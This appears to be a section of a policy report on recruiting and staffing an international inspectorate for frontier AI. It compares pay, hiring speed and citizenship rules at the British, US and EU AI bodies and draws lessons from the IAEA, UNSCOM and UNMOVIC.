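The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence this autumn. It has received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A separate $10 million loan, spread over two years, brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Most of the disagreement about how far the center lags behind the British institute in funding comes from whether the loan is counted. Transformer calculates that the institute has almost six times as much money when the loan is included, and the ratio rises to more than eight to one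 when it is not.

The center's headcount is harder to establish. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. If that comparison is with the institute's 100-odd technical staff, the center has about 30 people. Some of its staff have left, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July that recruiting for government is difficult, and that people who test AI models are even harder to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants the center to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", which he conceded takes money. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman whose bill would write the center into law, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million a year. His bill provides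 $20 million, the most that the House's spending rules currently allow.

Higher pay would not have prevented the leadership turnover at CAISI, the US center. In April 2026, the government appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and removed him four days later. The Washington Post, cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, reported that the White House had realized he used to work for Anthropic. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over about a week later and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center still had no permanent leader in November.

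Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety in July, so a past job at an AI company was evidently not disqualifying in itself. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic specifically. Candidates now have to consider whether a former employer might fall out of favor, which they cannot predict and which is unrelated to their own conduct.

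The administration has also made the work less attractive. In June, it stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models. The British institute advertises the chance to publish, and researchers without publications have less to show their next employer. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an October report by The Information that the White House planned to bring in three of the center's senior officials. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money from the move, which could help it recruit.

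Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to the New York Times. The Australian one opened in 2026, after Leung visited the country to advise its government. These institutes matter to an inspectorate mainly as future sources of staff from outside Britain and the United States, who would help it avoid looking like an Anglo-American project. But most are young, and the British institute is one of the largest and best-funded in the world, so it would be unwise to expect many experienced people from the others in the next few years.

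### What an inspectorate could copy

Class approvals are the easiest idea to transfer. Member states could approve categories of post, such as machine-learning engineer or hardware-security specialist, and let the director-general fill them quickly within a set number. An independent panel would review how the director-general used this power. In Britain, one department and one regulator could agree on the arrangement under an existing law, and the regulator could expand it once satisfied. But an inspectorate would need the consent of many governments, some of which would suspect that fast hiring was a way to fill the staff with Americans and Britons, who make up much of the available talent. The treaty should probably cap the share of fast-track recruits from any one country and require the inspectorate to publish every such appointment, not just the senior ones. Negotiators should settle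 the whole arrangement in the treaty, because a state that wants a weak inspectorate could block it later.

The institute's two-part salary can be used to estimate what a scarcity allowance would cost an inspectorate. In the table above, the allowance adds 63% to 101% to the base salary. Adding the same proportions to the net pay of 60 mid-P-4 engineers in Vienna would cost $5.6 million to $8.9 million a year. That is affordable, but probably more than the inspectorate needs to spend at first, since ordinary UN pay already compares well with the institute's. It could start by paying the allowance only to people who have worked on very large training runs and see whether it can fill its testing posts without offering it more widely. The institute's pension rule is also worth copying, because it keeps a temporary supplement from creating a permanent pension cost.

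Security vetting would be much harder to copy. The British government decides for itself whom to trust, and its vetting officers can check the records of people who have lived in Britain. An inspectorate would employ Americans, Chinese and others who have lived in many countries, and no single government would have records on all of them. If each state vetted its own citizens, the other states would have little reason to accept the results.

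Clearance would also be a problem because much of the evidence about secret data centers would come from national intelligence agencies, which might refuse to show it to inspectors they had not cleared. The inspectorate could reduce this problem by dividing its work so that most staff never need classified material, and by keeping a small group of analysts whom several governments have agreed to brief. But it would then have the same gap between technical knowledge and classified discussion that Wallich describes at the institute.

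The institute also depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, and they do not always give it early access to their models. Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 before the model's release on 1 September. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share two sets of new models with the institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Early access is one of the main attractions it offers recruits, so each refusal makes its jobs a little less appealing.

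A treaty could make inspectors' jobs more attractive in one respect by giving them a legal right of access. The institute's researchers are not told how companies train their best models, according to the New York Times, whereas inspectors would need to read the training logs. Davies told the newspaper that companies fix the weaknesses his team finds and "actually strengthen their system with us". But companies would be more guarded with an inspector whose report could lead to sanctions. People who enjoy the institute's cooperative work may not enjoy inspecting, so recruiters should describe the job honestly before anyone moves to Vienna.

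The American center's experience mainly suggests ways to protect the inspectorate from its member states. A fixed term for the director-general, with dismissal only by a large majority of members, would prevent one government from removing a director within days. A multi-year budget would let the inspectorate offer contracts longer than a year. States will also want the right to refuse individual inspectors, as they can at the IAEA. The treaty could grant that right but forbid states to reject everyone who once worked for a particular company. Otherwise the United States could exclude all former Anthropic staff and China could exclude former staff of every American company, which would deprive the inspectorate of most of the people who know how to train a frontier model.

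## What the EU AI Office shows about hiring under multinational staff rules

The AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, is the closest existing equivalent to an international AI inspectorate. It recruits from many countries into a civil service with fixed grades, under staff rules that it did not write. Since 2 August 2026, it has also had binding powers over AI companies, which the British and American institutes lack. The main ones, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, are to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. On 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent its first formal requests for information, including some to developers of the most advanced models.

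The Office has an easier task than an inspectorate in one respect, because it employs no American or Chinese officials and so never has to build a team from rival powers. But most of the companies it oversees are foreign, and its legal powers do not guarantee quick access to their models. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model following US export control orders.

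### Two years of staffing figures

In May 2024, the Commission announced that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). A year later, it had 100 and planned to reach 140 by the end of 2025 (Kroet, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, 2025). By that autumn, it had more than 125 and planned to hire another 35 before the year ended (Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*).

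The Office took almost two years to reach the size announced for its opening. In spring 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, which oversees the most capable models, and that most of those had technical backgrounds.

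Politico counted 37 officials in the safety unit when the new powers began, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). Stan gives 36. The New York Times put the unit at about 40 in late September, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. A few arrivals and departures or different ways of counting may explain the differences, but the unit clearly did not grow much in the months when its workload rose most.

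The Commission expects about 40 more contract posts during 2027, shared between the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance. The two units had 71 people between them in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that they needed at least 200. In September 2026, eight think tanks asked for 160 staff by 2030, up from 36, according to a brief Czech report, AI Founders' *EU Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The starting figure suggests they meant the safety unit, which would have to add about 30 people a year.

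The British institute has added about 40 technical staff a year. The Office's 40 posts include lawyers, paralegals and administrators, so its technical staff will grow more slowly.

### What the Commission offered in July 2026

In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the European Commission sought contract agents, the temporary staff whom EU institutions hire alongside permanent officials. Technology specialists, legal officers and operations specialists would enter function group IV, and paralegals the lower function group III. The technology specialists could come from ten fields, including model testing, security, auditing and AI chips. Lawyers needed two or three years' relevant experience, depending on their degree. The Commission set no such minimum for technology specialists, which leaves room for young experts whom UN experience rules might exclude.

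The posts are in Brussels, with a first contract of one year and extensions up to a total of six years. They depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its financial plan for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop recruitment. Candidates therefore had to apply by 8 September 2026 without knowing whether the posts would exist.

The call gives no salaries. According to the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a companion notice for an administrative assistant, a recruit's grade and step depend on previous professional experience. Staff may receive expatriation and family allowances, and they pay an EU tax on their salaries. Transformer found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025. Even the top of that range is below the $132,700 starting pay for a P-4 in Vienna, but the real difference is probably smaller because the advertised figures may leave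 out the allowances.

Applicants must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. They must also pass a computer-based multiple-choice test run by EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office. They may apply before taking the test, but they must both register in EPSO's database and fill in the Commission's own form. When a post becomes vacant, officials search the forms for suitable people and may invite them to the test or an interview. Since posts will open throughout 2027, someone who applied in September 2026 could wait four to sixteen months to start.

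### Pay, speed and the missing leaders

Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but do not compete with what AI experts earn. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales. The British institute can double an engineer's base salary with an allowance, while the Commission's 2026 notices include nothing comparable. Tying grade and step to experience probably makes the problem worse, because a 25-year-old sought by several AI companies would start near the bottom. In August 2026, Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain was still asking for competitive salaries and secure contracts.

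The Office also lost candidates because hiring took several months, according to Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. He told Transformer in 2025 that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The Commission seems to have recognized the problem. In 2026 it advertised for an administrative assistant whose work may include making the Office's recruitment faster and better organized. But the test, the database and the dependence on next year's budget remain.

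The AI Office's two most important scientific posts took longest to fill. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported at the launch that only the head of the safety unit and the chief scientific adviser had yet to be appointed. Several of the other leaders had already been working on AI policy for the Commission. The Commission's existing staff could supply managers and policy experts within weeks, but not AI scientists.

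The Commission first looked among its own staff for the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, thought it highly unlikely that the EU institutions already employed a suitable scientist. They warned that the Office would struggle to attract other researchers without a well-qualified adviser. The Commission advertised the post in November and December 2024 and received dozens of applications, but it still had no adviser a year later. It announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), about 20 months after applications closed and a day after it began enforcing AI Act rules.

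The safety unit had no permanent head from June 2024 until January 2026, and the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, filled in. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, describes Delescluse as having two decades of experience in digital policy. He also has a doctorate in neuroscience, but Politico found no specific experience in AI safety. His appointment filled the vacancy, but AI researchers would not know him from their own field. Abate's appointment may partly make up for that.

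It is hard to say how much damage the vacancies did. The unit still produced a code of practice for the most capable models in 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, though Meta refused. The code missed its May deadline, but an official attributed the delay to requests for a longer consultation. The vacancies more likely hurt recruitment, because for a year and a half nobody could tell applicants who would run the unit.

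### Citizenship, national balance and Brussels

The citizenship rule shrinks an already small pool of candidates. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that few AI experts have European nationality and that many of them move to the United States for higher pay. The British institute has almost no such limit on its technical posts. EU rules allow the institutions to employ non-EU citizens under certain conditions, but doing so can provoke political opposition. In 2023, the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist for competition cases, and she withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from French President Macron. The 2026 call kept the citizenship requirement, which does not apply to the Office's independent scientific panel.

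The rule excludes foreigners but not EU citizens who work abroad, and the Office has recruited well among them. Jan Brauner, the safety unit's first staff member, came from Oxford and the research organization RAND. Simon Möller had worked for Google in Zurich, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK AI Security Institute. They and Abate, who is Italian, had all been working in Britain or Switzerland. An inspectorate limited to citizens of its member states should search wherever those citizens work, instead of waiting for governments to propose people at home.

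The effect of national balance on hiring is harder to assess. Transformer reported that pressure to represent all 27 nationalities had slowed hiring. Baneth doubted that any binding rule required this and suspected an unspoken political wish. The Commission's 2026 notice supports his reading. It encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, Poland and Sweden, but reserves no posts for them and promises to hire on merit. Outsiders cannot tell whether managers still feel the pressure when they choose between candidates.

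Location remains as much of an obstacle to hiring as before. Pal said that European AI experts who stay in Europe tend to choose cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam over Brussels. The 2026 notice offers some teleworking, but an engineer would still have to move to Brussels for an initial one-year contract.

### Whom the Office hired and whom it lost

Despite all this, the Office recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. Möller, a former Google employee, stayed through the long vacancy and the start of enforcement, and in 2026 was head of a strand of the safety work.

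At least two people moved from the Office to the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, the reverse of Grosse-Holz's move. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor in 2023, joined the Commission in early 2025 and had left by August 2026. These are only the departures that became public, so they can't be used to calculate a turnover rate, but they suggest that the Office competes with other public employers as well as with AI companies. The British institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, roughly 90 of them technical, and started with £100 million, more than double the Office's €46.5 million.

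### What a founding statute could change

The AI Office had to accept the Commission's staff rules, but the founders of an inspectorate could write their own. Their statute could authorize the scarcity allowance discussed earlier and let managers set a recruit's starting pay step by skill instead of years worked. It could also replace the general test with a technical interview and a practical task, and set a deadline of perhaps eight weeks for a hiring decision.

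One-year contracts would work even less well for an inspectorate than for the Office, because training as long as the IAEA's would take up half of the first contract. A three-year first contract would solve this, but without a multi-year budget the director-general would have to add the same funding warning that the Commission put in its call.

The statute could also prevent a long vacancy in the chief scientist's post by requiring an open search from the first day and barring inspections until the post is filled. But a state could then delay inspections by blocking the appointment, so the director-general should be able to name an acting chief scientist if the members fail to agree within, say, six months.

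Citizenship matters more for a global inspectorate than for the Office. If the United States stayed out of the agreement and only citizens of member states could apply, the inspectorate could not hire most of the Americans who have trained frontier models. Its statute could open technical posts to all nationalities. The Scott Morton case suggests opening whole categories of post at once, to avoid a political dispute over each foreign recruit. Some members would still refuse to let a citizen of a non-member country read their companies' code, and staff rules cannot resolve that objection.

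A multinational inspectorate will face pressure to balance its staff by nationality. If 60 states joined and shared 200 inspector posts equally, each would have three or four, but most of those states have nobody who has worked on a large training run. The statute could measure balance across the whole staff, so that lawyers, analysts and interpreters came from many countries while managers chose engineers on merit. The people who judge the training logs would then come from a handful of countries, and some governments would use this to dispute findings. That is probably still better than having nationally balanced teams that cannot read the logs.

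Any single headquarters will also be in the wrong place for most candidates. The statute can allow regional offices, but members will bargain over where to put them and may reward favored cities rather than choose places where engineers want to live.

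## Choosing between direct hires, government loans and outside experts

The EU AI Office took almost two years to reach the size the Commission had announced for its opening, and the first inspections under a treaty on frontier AI could hardly wait that long. Instead of hiring everyone itself, an inspectorate can borrow staff from governments or pay outsiders for particular jobs. Borrowing staff was the fastest way to get inspectors into the field in Iraq, but Iraq could easily accuse them of working for the governments that paid them. Outsiders can supply skills an inspectorate needs for only a few weeks a year, but those who know most about frontier AI often earn their living from AI companies.

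### Hiring directly, as the IAEA does

The IAEA and the OPCW employ their own inspectors. Those at each agency answer to one director-general, who can decline to renew their contracts, and they stay long enough to get to know the sites and files.

Direct hiring depends on a reliable budget. On 1 June 2025, 199 of the IAEA's 1,335 regular professional posts (about 15%) were vacant, according to its *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). Each vacancy drew an average of 142 applicants, but budget constraints had delayed recruitment. Over two years, the agency appointed 175 people while 249 left. An inspectorate that relies only on direct hires will shrink in the same way whenever its members hold back money.

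Open recruitment also leaves some regions underrepresented. The IAEA had 31 fewer staff from North America and 52 fewer from the Far East than those regions' budget contributions would warrant. These figures cover all professions, so the gap among inspectors may be smaller. Still, an AI inspectorate would need American and Chinese experts most, and should not expect open recruitment to bring them in.

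The IAEA supplements its staff with individual consultants, whom it engages for a defined task with an end date. It had 280 in June 2025, about one for every four regular professional staff. They are often available at short notice, and the agency has tightened their contracts to prevent conflicts of interest and commercial advantage. An AI inspectorate could use consultants to build or test its tools while it fills its permanent posts.

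### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

UNSCOM, the first UN commission for Iraq, had an inspection team in the country within two months of its creation in 1991. It had no approved budget and could offer only short-term posts. Governments supplied and paid almost all its staff, in New York and in the field, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a comparison of the two commissions. The chairman spent much of his time asking governments for money and equipment. UNSCOM had no steady income until 1996, when it began receiving 0.8% of the revenue from Iraqi oil sales.

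*Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996), by a former UNSCOM inspector, describes how the loans worked. Over five years, hundreds of weapons experts joined inspection teams for two weeks or more at a time. They came mainly from ten countries, and many worked in national defense laboratories. A small headquarters staff planned each mission, and the team assembled in Bahrain, flew to Iraq, wrote its report and disbanded.

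Some of these people could see things a generalist would have missed. Iraq claimed that a plant called Al Hakam made a biological pesticide. Inspectors found that its spray drier could produce particles too fine to settle on crops but about the right size to be inhaled deep into the lungs. Documents later confirmed that Iraq had intended the plant for biological weapons, and UNSCOM demolished it in June 1996. Iraq also claimed that it had only done laboratory research on the nerve agent VX. In 1996, after UNSCOM had found evidence of a much larger program, Iraq admitted producing 3.9 metric tons, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005).

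Many governments lent UNSCOM their best experts in the early years and less experienced people later. UNSCOM often could not get the same inspectors back for a follow-up visit, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about a site that earlier inspectors already knew. Tucker considered people who had served on several inspections particularly valuable, because the evidence at a factory with both civilian and military uses tends to lie in small details. An AI inspectorate that borrowed engineers for two weeks at a time would have the same trouble with a company's training logs, because each engineer would leave soon after learning what is normal there.

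The loyalty of inspectors on loan from governments was also a problem. They had orders not to take instructions from any government, but Tucker thought national interests influenced many of them anyway, perhaps unconsciously. Iraq accused UNSCOM of collecting intelligence for a few member states and for a time barred American inspectors. UNMOVIC concedes that close cooperation with some governments created a strong perception that the United States, and to a lesser degree Britain, had compromised UNSCOM's independence.

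### What UNMOVIC changed

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999. According to the Arms Control Association, one reason for ending government staff loans was to keep governments from planting intelligence agents in inspection teams. Under the plan of UNMOVIC's chairman, former IAEA head Hans Blix, the UN would pay the staff, who could take no instructions from governments (United Nations, 2000). UNMOVIC could accept experts free of charge only in special circumstances and with his express approval.

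UNMOVIC lost some experience in the change. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by April 2000, and the rest had to compete with outsiders for the new jobs. Blix thought some of them would probably succeed and considered their knowledge of the files necessary, according to the Arms Control Association's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food*. UNMOVIC eventually kept about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff.

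Direct hiring took months longer than borrowing staff from governments. UNMOVIC, which hired directly, began work in March 2000 and scheduled its first training course for July, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating Inspections*. It considered itself ready for some inspections by about the end of August, according to the association's *UNMOVIC Releases Modified Readiness Report*. That was eight months after the Security Council's decision, compared with two months for UNSCOM, which relied on borrowed staff. Iraq then kept inspectors out until late 2002, which gave UNMOVIC two more years to recruit and train. An AI inspectorate should not count on such a delay, and it would have no predecessor whose staff it could rehire.

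UNMOVIC's staff were also far more international, coming from 44 countries compared with about 12 before, according to The Independent. The Mail & Guardian counted 27 Americans (10% of the staff), 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 Britons. It also reported that governments had provided about half the staff, which seems to contradict UNMOVIC's claim that it recruited nearly everyone as a UN employee. Governments probably proposed many candidates, whom UNMOVIC then hired on UN contracts. UNMOVIC did not need a government's permission to hire someone. In October 2002 a British minister told Parliament that he knew of seven Britons working there full time, but that UNMOVIC had no obligation to inform him when it hired one (Hansard, 2002).

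If that is right, an AI inspectorate can let governments suggest people without losing much independence, as long as it chooses among the candidates, pays those it picks and decides whether to renew their contracts.

Both commissions had critics. Some people evidently expected UNMOVIC to have less expertise than its predecessor, because RFE/RL quoted a denial that expertise had declined. That denial was about the commissioners who advised Blix, not the inspectors. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, objected that the Security Council would have a much larger role in managing UNMOVIC, and argued that the commission could succeed only while the Council supported it. Paying inspectors UN salaries makes them independent of their own governments, but it does not protect the organization when the Council is divided.

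UNMOVIC concluded that fixed-term UN contracts are better than government loans, because staff on loan will always seem to owe their first loyalty to their governments. This conclusion calls for some caution because UNMOVIC was judging its own methods, but it also acknowledged problems that direct hiring did not solve. Both UNMOVIC and its predecessor, UNSCOM, struggled to find chemical process engineers, fermenter experts and missile engineers, and UNMOVIC's field teams and report writers competed for the same few experienced people.

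UNMOVIC's inspections lasted only a few months before the war of March 2003, so nobody can say whether its staff would have matched UNSCOM's over several years. UNMOVIC believed that Iraq could not plausibly accuse its mixed teams of pursuing hidden agendas. That credibility did not prevent the war, but an AI inspectorate would need it whenever a government disputed a finding.

### Experts lent free of charge

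In 1997, while UNSCOM was still using staff lent free of charge, the UN General Assembly restricted the practice. Its resolution, summarized in the General Assembly's *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997), lets the UN accept such staff for very specialized work that nobody in the organization can do, once a budget has been approved, or for urgent, temporary help with a new or expanded mandate. The UN may not seek free staff to save money or use them to fill approved posts. It must tell all member states about each need, so that the same few governments do not always supply the people.

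Governments that lent staff had defended the practice. In that year's debate, the Netherlands, speaking for the EU and nine associated countries, argued that the loans met specific needs and that earlier Assembly resolutions had encouraged them, according to a UN General Assembly record. The argument has some force for a new inspectorate, which would have an expanded mandate and very specialized work from its first day. The resolution would let it borrow staff only at the start.

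The UN also generally bars lent staff from supervising regular employees. This seems sensible, because a team leader on a government's payroll could steer an inspection. Lent staff may not take a post in the UN secretariat until six months after their loan ends. This makes it harder for governments to place their own people in permanent jobs, but an AI inspectorate with the same rule would have to wait half a year to hire a good engineer it had on loan. It could instead let lent staff compete for permanent posts immediately, with nobody from their own country on the selection panel.

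The IAEA, which has its own rules, uses loans more freely. Its "cost-free experts" work at the agency while their governments pay for their posts. They come through support programs, 24 of which are active, according to the IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes*. The first began in 1977. The six areas of work in Britain's program include consultants and cost-free experts, training courses, and instruments, according to the UK government's *UK Safeguards Support Programme*. The number of cost-free experts in Vienna is hard to establish because the staff count in the IAEA (2025) report on women in the secretariat excludes them. An AI inspectorate should publish how many it has, with each expert's nationality and duties, so that nobody can accuse it of hiding them.

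Much of the work that specialists on loan do for the IAEA is preparatory. For one recent task, 13 states and the European Commission supplied experts to help the agency model a secret nuclear plant and estimate how long the plant would take to process enough material to be a concern. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists the lenders, which included the United States and Russia. Experts from a similar mix of countries could estimate how long a hidden data center of a given size would need to train a banned model. With so many countries involved, one government would find it hard to skew the estimate in its favor. The inspectorate's own staff would then apply the estimate.

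Governments also pay for young recruits, whom the IAEA calls junior professional officers. Sixteen states have such arrangements, including the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, and they funded 57 officers in the two years to June 2025. This route could suit an AI inspectorate well, because it would admit talented people in their twenties who lack the experience that UN posts usually require. Few states have suitable young engineers, so the inspectorate could ask richer states to pay for posts open to any nationality.

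### Why a US-Chinese deal would need national inspectors

The choice between these routes arises only if the agreement creates an inspectorate. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) studied the same 99 inspection arrangements as Andersson Sundén and colleagues and likewise found that the two sides of a bilateral treaty inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more parties, states inspected each other in 53% of cases, a body created by the treaty inspected in 26%, and an existing outside body inspected in 21%.

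In a deal between the United States and China alone, each side would therefore want its inspectors to be loyal to their own government, although such loyalty damaged UNSCOM. Each government would still have to find its own inspectors, 94 of them if the 188 in the earlier illustration were split evenly. The US center that tests AI models seems to have about 30 staff in all, so the US government would have to borrow people from its national laboratories or hire contractors. It would face most of the choices in this section, but within one government.

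The data also suggest a use for a neutral body. Institutions carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which usually follow a suspicion of cheating, although they were inspectors in only 21% of all the arrangements. The sample is small, and two-party treaties may have used challenges less. Still, the two governments could inspect each other routinely and send disputed findings to a small panel of specialists from other countries, whom both had approved in advance.

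The precedents have a bigger gap on access. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions usually received access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other examined particular items in more depth. Inspecting whole companies would require both wide and deep access between rivals. The data show what governments accepted between 1959 and 2015, which is not necessarily what worked, but Washington and Beijing may not readily agree to something so unusual.

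The team recommends starting with bilateral oversight of AI companies by governments while laying the groundwork for an international inspectorate. If governments do this, the first agreement should specify what happens to its inspectors if other countries join. UNSCOM's staff were not automatically transferred to UNMOVIC, and most of their experience was lost.

### Rosters, laboratories and independent evaluators

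UNMOVIC filled many of its staffing gaps from a roster. After its first training course, about half the trainees stayed in New York as core staff and the others became a reserve. Reservists received short-term UN contracts when UNMOVIC called them up. By the end, the roster held 350 trained experts from more than 50 countries, according to UN News' *Iraq*.

An AI roster of 350 people who each gave ten days a year in the field would supply 3,500 person-days. That is 38% of the visiting work in the illustration, or the field work of 67 full-time inspectors at the IAEA's average of 52 field days a year. But the inspectorate would have to train and vet all 350 people and persuade their employers to release them at short notice. The treaty could require member states to protect roster members' jobs, as many countries do for military reservists. Current employees of frontier AI companies could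 not inspect competitors, so the roster would have to draw mainly on universities, national institutes and other companies.

A roster needs a permanent organization to support it. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, warned that inspectors assembled hastily from member states would have uneven training and no experience working together, and would be suspected of bias. It wanted a small permanent body with a list of experts in every field. The Security Council instead closed UNMOVIC in 2007, and plans to preserve its expertise failed, according to The Herald.

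Laboratories can do work that is easy to separate from the inspection itself. The IAEA's network includes 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission. China, Russia and the United States take part, and the agency regularly compares the laboratories' results. When samples leave a site, the OPCW sends them to at least two designated laboratories, so that no single country's chemists decide a case.

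An AI inspectorate could use this model for examining chips, but two laboratories couldn't share a chip the way they share a chemical sample, because a chip is not much use to the second once the first has taken it apart. The inspectorate could instead check a laboratory's work by having scientists from a second country watch the examination, or by slipping in chips it had altered itself to see whether the laboratory noticed. It should probably also keep a small laboratory of its own for disputed cases, as the IAEA does near Vienna.

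**Scientific panels** mainly provide advice. The EU's AI Act provides for a panel of independent experts, up to 60 under the Commission's rules, who can alert the AI Office to risks from the most capable models. An inspectorate could ask such a panel to review its methods, but members with full-time jobs elsewhere would have little time for inspections.

**Independent evaluators** already test frontier models, so their work is the closest to what an inspectorate needs. They are also the hardest outsiders to use safely. Many sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said some had told her they watch their words so that the companies will invite them back. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has relied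 mainly on donations rather than company fees, but it still needs companies' cooperation to see unreleased models.

Caroline Siegel-Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, compares letting AI companies choose and pay their own evaluators with bond ratings before the 2008 crash, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. An inspectorate could go further by both choosing and paying the evaluator. Legal access to the models would matter as much as the money, since an evaluator who doesn't need the company's permission has less reason to worry about offending it.

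*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines the role of private auditors in nine audit regimes, mostly American. In aviation, where failures endanger outsiders and checking is expensive, public bodies take a large part in designing audits and in collecting and judging the evidence. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under public supervision. Applying this pattern to AI, the paper recommends that public staff take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit a company's management and security, and test models without that access.

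The division seems sensible for an inspectorate too, although the study compares who does what and does not measure which regimes work best. The study also suggests appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise. California could supply some names, since it passed a law in September creating a registry of AI evaluators. But an evaluator who has audited OpenAI for a fee should not inspect OpenAI for the treaty soon afterwards, so each commercial contract will slightly shrink the pool of eligible inspectors.

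### Few governments have anyone to lend

UNSCOM could borrow weapons experts because governments employed them, but most people who have trained frontier models work for AI companies. Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI, and neither has that many yet. The EU's safety unit, the American center and the technical side of the British institute have about 170 people in total. Lending 20 would take about 12% of their staff when all three have more work than before.

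Their governments might still agree to small loans of staff. Burnham has offered other countries the British institute's expertise, and a British-Australian agreement from May opens the way to staff exchanges between the two institutes, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. An exchange is easier on the lender than a loan, because the lender receives someone in return. The inspectorate could also give the lender something in return, by training a replacement or by giving the loaned engineer experience that no national institute can provide.

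Other specialists are easier to borrow. Many governments run supercomputing centers, whose engineers know how to count chips, trace cables and read power meters. These engineers can check an inventory without having trained a frontier model. Governments also employ cyber defenders, satellite analysts, customs investigators and biologists.

States may also refuse to let specialists travel or share what they know. Governments commonly restrict foreign travel by people with high security clearances, and in 2025 Chinese officials reportedly advised leading AI researchers to avoid the United States. Under American export law, explaining a controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export, even within the United States. Export controls already affect allies, as the EU's long wait for Anthropic's Mythos model showed.

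These limits would affect an inspectorate's everyday work. An American engineer who shows a Chinese colleague how to recognize a disguised training run also reveals something about how to organize one. The lending state might forbid such conversations, in which case the two could examine the same logs but not discuss them. Hiring the American directly would not solve the problem, because export law would still apply.

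UNSCOM borrowed satellite photographs that were classified so highly that only the chairman's office and chief inspectors could see them, and its analysts could not keep copies. The United States then lent it a U-2 surveillance aircraft, and the analysts could keep the developed film. Governments that will not share AI know-how might similarly lend tools whose output everyone can read, such as power meters or trusted computers for repeating a calculation. The inspectorate would first have to check the tools for hidden functions.

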